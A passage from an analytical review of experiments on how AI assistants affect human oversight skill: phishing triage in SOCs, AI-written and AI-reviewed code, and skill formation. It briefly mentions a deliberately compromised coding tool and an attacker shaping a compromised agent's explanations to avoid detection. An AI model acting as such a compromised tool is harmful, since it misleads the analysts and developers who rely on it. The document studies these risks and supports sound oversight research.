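| Malicious, but the agent called it harmless: analyst cleared it | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. The agent helped analysts clear harmless emails, which the control group was quite bad at. But analysts also showed automation bias. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw that verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those who judged the same kind of email on their own.

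Bono stresses that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them, noting that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. The third row supports this only weakly. Each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from roughly 13 points fewer mistakes to 25 points more.

The aided analysts may have become worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones, or they may only have wanted more evidence before flagging an email. Bono doesn't calculate d', the measure of sensitivity, but the published percentages allow a rough estimate for emails that the agent called harmless. Hits are planted malicious emails that analysts flagged, and false alarms are harmless emails they flagged.

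| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 83% | 35% | 0.95 + 0.39 = 1.34 |
| With the agent | 54% | 14% | 0.10 + 1.08 = 1.18 |

Sensitivity was slightly lower with the agent, but the gap of 0.16 could easily be chance because each analyst had only one planted miss. The response threshold rose much more, from 0.39 to 1.08 standard deviations above the average harmless email. That rise alone would have led analysts with the agent to miss about 40% of the planted emails, so it accounts for roughly 23 of the 29 extra percentage points in the miss rate. This estimate pools analysts who probably had different thresholds, and it assumes, as is usual, two equally wide bell curves.

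A higher threshold was a reasonable response to what Bono told the analysts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* reviews older laboratory studies in which people who heard that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time followed about that share of its alarms. Someone who hears that "harmless" verdicts are right 95% of the time has good reason to accept most of them.

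Accepting them also raised analysts' overall scores. With the agent, analysts gained about 4 points each across the 19 harmless emails and lost about 1.2 on the planted one. An analyst with the control group's sensitivity who believed the briefing and cared only about points would be expected to miss about 69% of the planted emails. The analysts in the trial were more suspicious of the agent than the scoring rewarded. But a missed attack in a real SOC can do far more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, so behaviour that was sensible in the trial could be dangerous at work.

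Banstola and colleagues report that analysts at the university SOC heard about the AI companion's limitations and data sources before they used it, and were instructed to treat its output as decision support. A vaguer briefing might have produced different results, but the deployment didn't test whether such advice helps people catch errors.

The order of the emails may also explain part of the 46%. Aided analysts worked through five emails labelled malicious, four of which were, and then 20 emails containing a single threat. The control group's threats appeared at random points. People who have stopped finding threats may raise their threshold for calling an email malicious even if nobody shows them a verdict. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate on the planted emails would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does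 not report it.

The planted errors differ from real ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Bono made them from emails that the agent had correctly identified as malicious. Emails that really fool the agent are probably harder, so unaided analysts might miss more than 17% of them. But Bono also removed anything in the borrowed explanations that obviously conflicted with the email, whereas a real mistaken explanation may contain a conflict that helps analysts notice the error. An attacker who had compromised the agent would also want its explanations to avoid obvious conflicts.

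In a side result, analysts with less than a year of experience had a recall 8 to 9 percentage points higher than the others. Bono suggests this is because juniors spend more of their working day on reported phishing emails. If so, senior analysts may have lost some of this skill through lack of practice before any AI took over the task. But the juniors may have flagged more emails of every kind, which would also raise their recall.

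### Letting the agent close "harmless" emails

Microsoft's product closes emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that the trial supports this arrangement. Most reported emails are harmless, so reviewing them takes up most of the analysts' time. Analysts who know the agent's verdict also tend to agree with it, so Bono concludes that having them review these emails adds minimal protection.

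The trial's figures give a rough estimate of what a SOC would gain and lose. If employees report 1,000 emails, of which 11.9% are malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall flags about 95 of the 119 malicious emails and marks about 24 as harmless. The totals in the table below are rough calculations from Bono's published rates, and Bono does not report them.

| | Analysts review everything without the agent | Analysts review everything with the agent's verdicts | Agent closes what it calls harmless |
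|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 95 threats the agent flags | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| Missed, of 24 threats the agent marks harmless | 4 | 11 | 24 |
| All threats missed | 21 | 22 | 35 |
| Harmless emails flagged | 311 | 133 | 13 |
| Analyst hours | 39 | 32 | 5 |

The hours are based on a guess that the times in Bono's table are in minutes. The table gives the average time per email as between 1.8 and 2.8 seconds, which is too short to open a folder of evidence.

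The last two rows are a good argument for Microsoft's arrangement. A team that currently ignores most reported emails could start handling them if the work took five hours instead of 32. Bono suggests that some organisations may have found too few threats per hour of work to justify assigning analysts to it. Analysts would also wrongly flag about a tenth as many harmless emails.

But reviewing the agent's "harmless" verdicts gives more than minimal protection. Analysts who see those verdicts still catch about 13 of the 24 threats that would otherwise get through. That takes about 27 extra hours, or two hours per threat caught, plus the time to deal with 120 more false alarms. Many organisations would spend that time to stop a phishing email that could let an intruder into their network, though others would find better uses for it.

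Bono also treats the analysts' agreement with the agent as fixed. If it comes mostly from a higher threshold, as the d' estimate suggests, a SOC could try showing analysts the agent's verdicts only on the emails it flags, and having them review the rest without knowing what it decided. At the rates in the trial, they would miss about 15 threats, fewer than in any column of the table. They would also need about 40 hours and flag more than 300 harmless emails, so this would be practical only for a sample. Analysts who guessed that the agent hadn't flagged the emails they were reviewing might also be less vigilant anyway.

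The case for closing emails automatically gets stronger as agents improve. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent that investigates security incidents in cloud systems. It caught 97.1% of true threats, missing 14 of 475, and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The paper cites operational data suggesting that Tier 2 analysts usually catch 85% to 90% of threats and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. A phishing agent with the same recall would mark only three or four of the 119 threats as harmless. If analysts reviewing its closures still caught 54% of those, they would spend about 14 hours on each threat they caught. They would probably catch fewer, because anyone briefing them could truthfully say that more than 99% of "harmless" verdicts are right.

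These averages are a poor guide to what would happen in a deliberate attack. An attacker who finds a style of email that the agent reliably marks as harmless can send many copies, and all of them will get through if nobody reviews closures. Reviewers who catch about half of such emails would probably stop the campaign after a few copies, if someone follows up on what they find.

Closing emails automatically also changes what analysts practise on. About 12% of the reported emails are malicious, but with an agent of 80% precision, four-fifths of the emails that reach analysts would be malicious. Analysts would see many more attacks per hour, which could make them better at spotting the kinds that the agent already recognises. But they would see almost none of the ordinary emails, and none of the attacks that the agent misses.

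### A larger gain with no sign of a wrong verdict

Security vendors more often cite *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience in SOC work and incident response to investigate alerts either with Dropzone AI's agent or by hand. Each person investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to a cloud storage bucket and one about a burst of failed logins.

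The group with the agent took 58 minutes on the first alert and 30 on the second, while the group working by hand took 105 and 78. The agent group was also more accurate, but accounts differ on how much. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* gives accuracy as 97% with the agent and 68% without on the first alert, and 85% and 63% on the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) has the same figures for the agent group but 86% and 81% for the manual group. The gain on the second alert is either 22 percentage points or 4, depending on the source. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) gives the gains as 22% on the first alert and 29% on the second, which matches the gaps in Dropzone's figures but with the two alerts swapped.

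Dropzone says it commissioned the study. The alliance says its own analysts handled the data and that Dropzone, a corporate member, supported the project without influencing the content. Vendor funding doesn't make the speed gains implausible, and Microsoft's trial has a similar conflict of interest. The published summaries include no example of the agent being wrong, which is a more serious problem for assessing analysts' skill at checking it. The study focused on alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", and Dropzone AI describes both alerts as Tier 2 cases that had already passed triage, so participants could not catch an attack that the agent had dismissed.

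This also limits what the other measures can show. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which the study presents as evidence against overreliance. But people who rely heavily on an agent that happens to be right will look well calibrated. Overconfidence would show up only if they stayed just as confident when the agent was wrong.

The study does contain some evidence that AI can protect the quality of human work. From the first alert to the second, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the agent group. The alliance attributes the drop to fatigue, and tired analysts are less thorough, but the second alert was also of a different kind, which may explain part of the drop.

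After the session, 94% of the agent group said they viewed AI more positively. That is good news for a company trying to persuade its analysts to adopt a tool, but it also gives a manager who wants them to keep checking the tool a reason to find out what they do when it fails.

### Smaller experiments

Several smaller experiments mostly used students or other non-experts, so they give weaker evidence about professionals. But some examined things that the two large trials did not.

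In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave six security tasks to 21 master's students. Eleven worked unaided, and ten could use any language model they liked. The group allowed to use language models did better on the easy and medium tasks, especially at recognising legitimate emails. On one legitimate message, 88% of that group answered correctly, compared with 18% of the unaided group. On a hard question about choosing a defence strategy, several students with a language model gave a wrong answer.

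The students who used language models also gave more similar answers. In one task, students matched four defence strategies to four kinds of threat. All of those using models paired backup capacity with ransomware and decoy systems with advanced, long-running attacks, while 55% of the unaided students chose each pairing. Both pairings are reasonable, so the similarity mostly helped. But similar answers would make a second opinion less useful in a SOC, since a colleague who consulted the same model might repeat its mistake.

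Pekaric and colleagues also report that psychological resilience, measured with a short questionnaire, correlated with performance much more strongly among the students who used a language model. They suggest that resilient people make better use of AI. That group had only ten people and assignment was not random, so this is at best a hypothesis to test in a larger study.

People may distrust advice more when they know it comes from an AI, which could in principle protect them from bad advice. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, tested this with 57 computer science master's students. Each student read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre about software vulnerabilities and judged how likely attackers were to exploit them. Each report came with a recommended rating of medium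 or high, which the researchers had switched to the wrong one for half of the reports. They attributed the recommendations either to an analyst with 15 years of experience or to a machine-learning system with high accuracy scores.

The AI label nearly doubled the odds that a student would disagree with a recommendation, but students did not reliably reject the wrong ones. The odds of disagreement were about 40% higher for wrong recommendations than for right ones, and this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The label seems to have made students more sceptical of both right and wrong recommendations. Students with some security experience disagreed less often overall, and the researchers found no sign that they were better at identifying wrong recommendations. These results are discouraging for the use of warning labels to improve checking, though the students had only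 about three hours of training and professionals may do better.

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied how trust changes during a session of simulated triage in which some of the AI's recommendations were misleading. Participants who saw early successes moved towards accepting its recommendations almost automatically, while those who noticed early errors kept checking and overriding the AI even after it improved. Participants were also more likely to accept recommendations that were worded assertively. These patterns are plausible, but the evidence that early errors caused the scepticism is weak. Malamas and Koutras write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same AI behaviour, so the participants who became sceptical may have been more careful from the start.

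Interface designers would need better evidence on how trust signals affect analysts' decisions. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), few studies have examined this, particularly when one kind of error is more serious than the other.

An assistant can also leave the verdict to the analyst. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes one that suggests which records to look at and shows the evidence for and against each type of intrusion. Thirteen non-experts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately with it and took 24% less time. Analysts should get more practice with such a tool than with the phishing agent, because they have to make the judgement themselves. But the tool can still steer them away from the record that matters, and the reported results don't show whether they would notice.

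### Rare threats and frequent false alarms

An AI changes how often analysts see real threats, which can affect detection even if the AI never gives a wrong verdict. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* tested this with impossible-travel alerts like the one on the accountant's account. The participants, recruited mostly through a university, played junior analysts deciding which of 50 alerts to escalate. They had a playbook of common innocent causes and typical travel times. Half of the alerts were false alarms for 25 participants, and 86% were for the other 26.

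Participants in the second group took about 40% longer than those in the first, and their median precision was 33%, compared with 80%. They caught 69% of real attacks on average, compared with 78%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that fewer false alarms would make analysts considerably more accurate.

But the drop in precision mostly reflects the mix of alerts. A person who catches 78% of attacks and flags 28% of harmless alerts, roughly the first group's averages, would have a precision of 74% on 25 attacks and 25 harmless alerts. On seven attacks and 43 harmless alerts, the same person would have a precision of 31% with no loss of skill. Based on the reported averages, the second group flagged a slightly smaller share of harmless alerts, about 23%, and its d' was about 1.24, compared with 1.36 for the first group. So the experiment provides little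 evidence that false alarms make people worse at recognising attacks, at least within an hour and at these rates.

Results may differ when malicious emails are much rarer. The paper cites a 2018 experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock varied the share of malicious emails. People became worse at detecting them when they were rare, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. That share is closer to what someone reviewing an agent's closures faces. In the phishing example, about 2.7% of the emails that the agent called harmless were malicious. With 97.1% recall, it would be about 0.4%.

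People may also find it harder to learn to detect threats when threats are rare. In a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which the same paper summarises, people trained on alerts of which either 52% or 12% were real threats. Everyone then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The people trained on the 52% set caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. A change in threshold alone cannot produce both results, so their sensitivity had apparently improved.

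Juniors may lose less useful practice to AI than feared. They now close routine alerts by the hundred, but very few of these are attacks, so the work may be a slow way to learn what an attack looks like. They could learn that part of the job faster if an agent forwarded them only suspicious cases. However, they would then see few of the ordinary cases against which an attack stands out, whereas Dutt and colleagues' participants saw plenty of harmless alerts too.

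### Why short sessions cannot show skill loss

Analysts in the phishing trial spent about 50 minutes on their emails, and participants in the Cloud Security Alliance study spent a few hours at most on two alerts. Both trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't, but neither had the AI group work without it afterward.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*. They asked 34 people without security expertise to classify three emails alone and three with a language model they could question. Some participants worked alone first, and others started with the model. People who moved from the model to independent work showed a learning effect, which the researchers take as a sign that language models could support long-term skill development. Performance on three emails soon afterward is weak evidence for this, since the model may have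 taught participants a few useful cues, such as checking the sender's domain, that they remembered only briefly.

In a second task, 24 people with a computer science background judged whether network traffic showed an intrusion. They missed fewer intrusions with the model's help, but everyone worked alone first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Across the experiments, the model's confident answers improved people's decisions when correct and amplified their mistakes when wrong.

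People may learn from good explanations over half an hour and do better on the next email, yet still lose the ability to investigate after months of reading explanations instead of looking for evidence. The analysts in Bono's trial had used the agent for less than an hour when 46% of them missed the planted email, so they had no time to become deskilled. Only retesting them without the agent, after months of using it, could show whether regular use erodes their skill.

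## Experiments on writing and reviewing code with AI

In 2022, two groups of researchers tested whether people write less secure code with an AI assistant, and came to different conclusions. Programmers who accept an assistant's code have to judge whether it is safe, so these experiments partly measure how well people check AI. Experiments on code review measure this more directly, because a reviewer's job is to find flaws.

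### Two early experiments

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related programming tasks (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022). Thirty-three of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. The AI users were less likely than the others to write a secure solution on four of the tasks.

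| Share of people with a secure solution | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results on the fifth task, in the programming language C, were mixed. On every task, AI users still rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. Some had tested only whether the code worked. One participant received insecure code for signing messages, fixed an error caused by a missing line, wrote tests to check that it ran correctly, and submitted it when it passed.

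AI users who trusted the assistant less were more likely to write secure solutions. On the folder task, those with secure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure solutions. People who understood the problem had better reasons to distrust the answer, so this doesn't show that distrust helps.

The evidence for harm is weaker than it appears in the table. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for people's backgrounds, AI users had roughly half the other group's odds of writing a secure solution, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.28 to 1.02 (p = 0.056). With the same controls, no single task showed a statistically significant difference after the paper's correction for multiple tests.

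In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students up to two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, half of them with a weaker version of Codex. They tested whether the AI users' rate of severe flaws per line was at least 10% higher than the other group's. They could reject this for code that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly failed to for code that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06), although the AI users' average there was lower. Of the flaws in the AI users' code, 63% came from what they had written themselves and 36% from suggestions they had accepted.

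These results conflict less than they seem to. The C task was also the one where Perry and colleagues saw no clear harm. People writing C by hand make a lot of memory errors, so an assistant that makes the same errors does little extra harm. In the encryption and signing tasks, the assistant often picked an unsafe method or library, and a student who didn't know about the problem had no reason to object.

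### What newer assistants changed

Later experiments have found no clear change in security and mixed effects on whether the code works. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. On the harder task, connecting a program to a Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 minutes without it.

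No solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security. Since every solution written without Copilot fell short, the study had little room to show that AI made code less secure. Developers recognised that their solution was insecure in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

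Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later reopened the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code based on security best practices. In the simpler task, setting up an encrypted connection, it fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified protocol, but only 42% of the programs that failed to check whether they had reached the right server. In the Gmail task, it didn't mention several missing protections. Developers could have caught some flaws just by asking for a review, but for the others they would have needed to know what was missing.

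*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 159 developers in three groups of 53, who used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. In the group without AI, 47 produced working code, as did 41 with the free version and 50 with the paid version. Their average security scores out of 5 were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version, but the differences were not statistically significant. Developers with AI did better mostly on well-known problems. About 40% of developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those with it, but around 95% of both left their program open to forged requests.

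Programming experience predicted better security. One standard deviation more experience raised the odds of passing a security check by 43% according to the paper's text, but by 23% according to its table. Both figures are statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Prior security experience made no significant difference.

The errors these assistants made were all unintended. Jost and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professional developers, in which those using a deliberately compromised tool were more likely to write insecure code. Their professional experience evidently did not reliably protect them.

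Most of these models are now old, and current ones may do much better on the same tasks. People may also have become better at using them. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which eight doctoral students repaired known security flaws with and without a small OpenAI model. The researchers expected more "fake fixes" with AI, meaning repairs that pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. They found two among 16 repairs without AI and none among 16 with it. The pilot is far too small to support a conclusion, and the researchers plan a full experiment with 60 participants.

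### Reviewers who start from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how people review code that an AI has already reviewed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still relied on this experiment in its summary of the field. The 29 participants had an average of 11 years of programming experience, and all but one were working developers. They wrote 72 reviews of small programs, 75 to 528 lines each, in which the researchers had planted 48 flaws. Most of the flaws made the code harder to maintain, and a minority made it give wrong results.

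Reviewers started from scratch, from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), or from a review that listed every planted flaw. The researchers had written the last kind themselves but presented it as the work of an AI.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in the review they received | n/a | 42% (average) | 100% |
| Planted flaws in their final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
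| Different lines of code they commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

People who started from ChatGPT's review didn't find more of the planted flaws than people who reviewed the code by hand. They reported more issues overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They also kept to the places ChatGPT had pointed out. On a number-conversion program, three people reviewing by hand made eight comments on places that neither of the others had mentioned, while those who started from ChatGPT's review made three such comments.

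Although the medians were equal, reviewers who used ChatGPT seem to have found few of the flaws it missed. If they kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings, they added only 8 percentage points to its 42%, which is about 14% of what it had missed. If they kept 89% of its correct findings, the same share they kept of all its comments, they found about 22% of what it had missed. Both estimates are rough because they mix averages and medians. The flaws ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, and the paper doesn't report how often unaided reviewers found them.

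There were only 24 reviews of each kind, so the published estimate is compatible with ChatGPT's review having either halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted flaw. The differences in time and confidence could also be due to chance. People with more years of programming experience were slightly more confident but no better at finding the flaws.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before they see the AI's comments. If people find half of the flaws and the AI independently finds 42%, together they would find 71%. The real figure would probably be lower, since some flaws are easy for both to find. Reviewing in this order would save no time, and the experiment did not test it.

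### A correct comment next to a serious flaw

An AI review can mislead without saying anything false, as illustrated by a function that one of the AI users submitted to Sandoval and colleagues. The function, which passed the basic tests, turns an item on the shopping list into a line of text and writes it into a fixed amount of memory. One of its flaws is trivial. C does not define what happens if the item has no name, but in practice the program usually just prints "(null)". A more serious one is that if the name is too long, the text runs past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever is stored there, which attackers can often exploit. MITRE ranked this kind of flaw first on its 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

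Suppose an AI reviewer's only comment is that a function doesn't handle items without a name, and it misses a serious flaw in the same line. The human reviewer reads the line, sees that the comment is right, and adds a check. Having seen the AI catch an obscure detail there, the human reviewer might naturally conclude that the line is now safe.

To find the serious flaw, the reviewer has to ask whether a name could be too long for the memory set aside for it. The program's users choose the names, and a setting at the top of the file gives the size of the memory. A reviewer who knows C would recognise the problem from `sprintf` on that line, which writes text without a length limit, and replace it with `snprintf`, which takes one. Without that knowledge, the reviewer would need another reason to be suspicious, and nothing in the AI's comment would provide one. This review would even look thorough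 if measured by which lines reviewers commented on, as in the table.

Real AI reviews contain similar omissions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted a bug in a function that estimates a rate between two known values. In all five reviews, the AI pointed out that the function assumes sorted data but missed the bug, which was the wrong method of estimation, and declared the code correct. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, though they could only report the omissions they knew about.

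Sometimes the AI mentions a serious flaw but accepts the code anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on proposed fixes that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong fixes and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A person who read these 16 reviews could catch the mistakes with little specialist skill, but a team that acted only on the verdicts would miss them.

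### When AI finds what people miss

AI reviewers can also be better at finding errors than the people they help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI trained to criticise AI-written code. These models caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

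Contractors working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They therefore did better than contractors working alone. But they contributed mainly by rejecting the critic's false alarms. If they had also found many bugs that the critic missed, without rejecting real ones, they would have caught more than the critic did.

This is consistent with the review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, where people found roughly what the AI had found plus a little more. In both cases, the number of flaws that a person and the AI caught together depended mostly on the AI. A team that switches to a better AI reviewer should therefore catch more flaws overall, even if its people get no better at noticing what the AI misses.

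Some AI reviewers find flaws that experienced people have missed. Sashiko, a system that reviews changes to the Linux kernel, found 53.6% of 1,000 bugs that developers later had to fix, according to its makers. They suggest that this is "in some sense" above human level, since human reviewers had missed all of them. But the set excludes every bug that human reviewers caught in time, so they would score zero on it however good they were. The result still shows that AI review can add a great deal to human review, though a fair assessment would also need to count its false alarms.

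AI reviewers may also examine things that human reviewers wouldn't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked scientists to assess AI reviews of published papers, and several were impressed that the AI had read the underlying code. One wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code". A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) expected AI to spot timing errors between parts of a program that a person with three minutes to look would never find.

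*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI reviews of code that AI agents had written. It warns that author and reviewer may share weaknesses, and so miss the same problems, if they use related models. The study could not measure how often this happens because its data didn't identify the underlying models or show which code was defective.

### From code to alerts

The narrowing of attention probably carries over to security analysts. The people in the review experiment were experienced professionals, and the programs were short enough for them to read every line. An analyst who gets an AI summary of the accountant's sign-in has a harder task, because the missing evidence may not be on the screen. The experiment also complements Bono's phishing trial, where the agent explicitly called a malicious email harmless, because people found few of the flaws that ChatGPT only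 failed to mention.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Most of the planted flaws had nothing to do with security, no attacker had chosen them, and reviewers spent about 40 minutes or more on each program. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many leave nearly half uninvestigated. An AI that examines alerts nobody would otherwise have opened can find more attacks, even if analysts then look only at what it flags. Large codebases are more like a SOC in this respect than the small programs in the experiment are.

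Code is also easier to recheck than a closed alert. A flaw stays in the program, where a later reviewer, a test or another AI can still find it, while the records behind the alert may expire. Developers can also run the code to see what it does, but this is a limited check on security. Participants in Perry and colleagues' experiment tested whether their code worked, and insecure code can pass such tests.

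The student results are more relevant to junior analysts than to experienced ones. Many of the students had never learned to recognise the relevant flaws, so their failures are not evidence that AI eroded a skill. The same applies to the professional developers who wrote insecure code with and without Copilot.

People might limit the risk by using AI only where they can judge its output. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers, several of whom described such a rule. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". But people reviewing code may be tempted to do the reverse. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, developers particularly liked letting the AI lead when a change was large or the code was unfamiliar, which is when they were least able to tell what it had left out.

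## Experiments that take the assistant away

To measure an analyst's skill, researchers have to take the AI assistant away, because results achieved with a good assistant reveal very little about the analyst. In Gan and Gan's model, for example, extra human skill hardly changes the share of errors caught while the strongest checker is working.

The usual experiment has some people learn or work with AI and others do the same without it, then tests everyone without it. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the groups should start out about equally able, and a gap in the final scores shows how AI affected what people learned. These experiments are small compared with the data that AI companies hold. But Fan (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026) points out that although companies can study millions of conversations, they can't tell from them whether users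 could do the task alone.

### Engineers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, mostly professional or freelance developers, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones.

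All participants had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that had access to their code and could write correct solutions to both tasks on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could. Participants then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, on the concepts they had just used. They had to explain ideas, read code and find bugs without AI.

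The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010), a gap of 15.4 percentage points. The paper and Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, both call this a 17% difference. Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, but its chart shows the second nearer 65%. The gap is therefore 15 to 17 percentage points. The AI group scored about a quarter lower than the group that coded by hand, so anyone who reads "17% lower" as a relative drop will underestimate the difference.

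The effect size (Cohen's d, not the sensitivity measure d') was 0.738, meaning the gap between the group averages was about three-quarters of the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user would rank below about 77% of the hand coders. The estimate is rough because the study had only 52 people, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3.

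The AI group finished in 23 minutes on average and the group without AI in 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The averages slightly understate the benefit of AI, because everyone with it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap in quiz scores between hand coders and AI users was largest on the debugging questions, which come closest to measuring the skill of checking an assistant's work, and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the hand coders learned from their mistakes. The median hand coder ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median AI user one. Some of these errors concerned what the quiz tested, such as forgetting to make the program wait for a result. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers broke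 down the scores by question type only afterwards and did not vary how many errors people ran into.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted them into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
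| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the hand coders, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. This gap does not prove that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more able or more curious to begin with. If so, the fair comparison is with the more able half of the hand coders, who presumably scored well above 67%. Even the engaged AI users may have learned less than they would have by hand.

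The people in the last row were slow and still scored lowest. They had the AI check their work but seem to have learned little from its corrections. Retyping the AI's code didn't help either, since people who did so scored about the same as people who pasted it. One participant wrote afterwards, "By using the AI assistant, I feel like I got lazy."

### What students remembered

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar gap and checked whether it lasted. They gave novice programming students three C tasks to do with either ChatGPT or an ordinary Google search, and analysed results from 55 students, 29 of whom had ChatGPT. The students answered ten questions about the tasks and their submitted code right after the tasks, then again 48 hours later.

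| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall score immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall score after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Could accurately recall a line of their own code, immediately | 48% | 85% |
| Could accurately recall a line of their own code, after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |

The ChatGPT users had higher programming scores but lower overall recall, so a teacher who saw only the programming scores would have misjudged which group had learned more. The differences in recall were statistically significant at both times, and the two groups forgot at about the same rate. This suggests that the ChatGPT users had learned less during the work itself, as one would expect if AI prevents learning rather than speeding up forgetting.

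They had also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24, so part of the gap may come from shorter practice. A team that used the saved time for training might close some of the gap. Recall is only loosely related to checking skill. A student who can't remember a line that ChatGPT wrote might still spot a bug in it when they see it again.

### Putting a price on help

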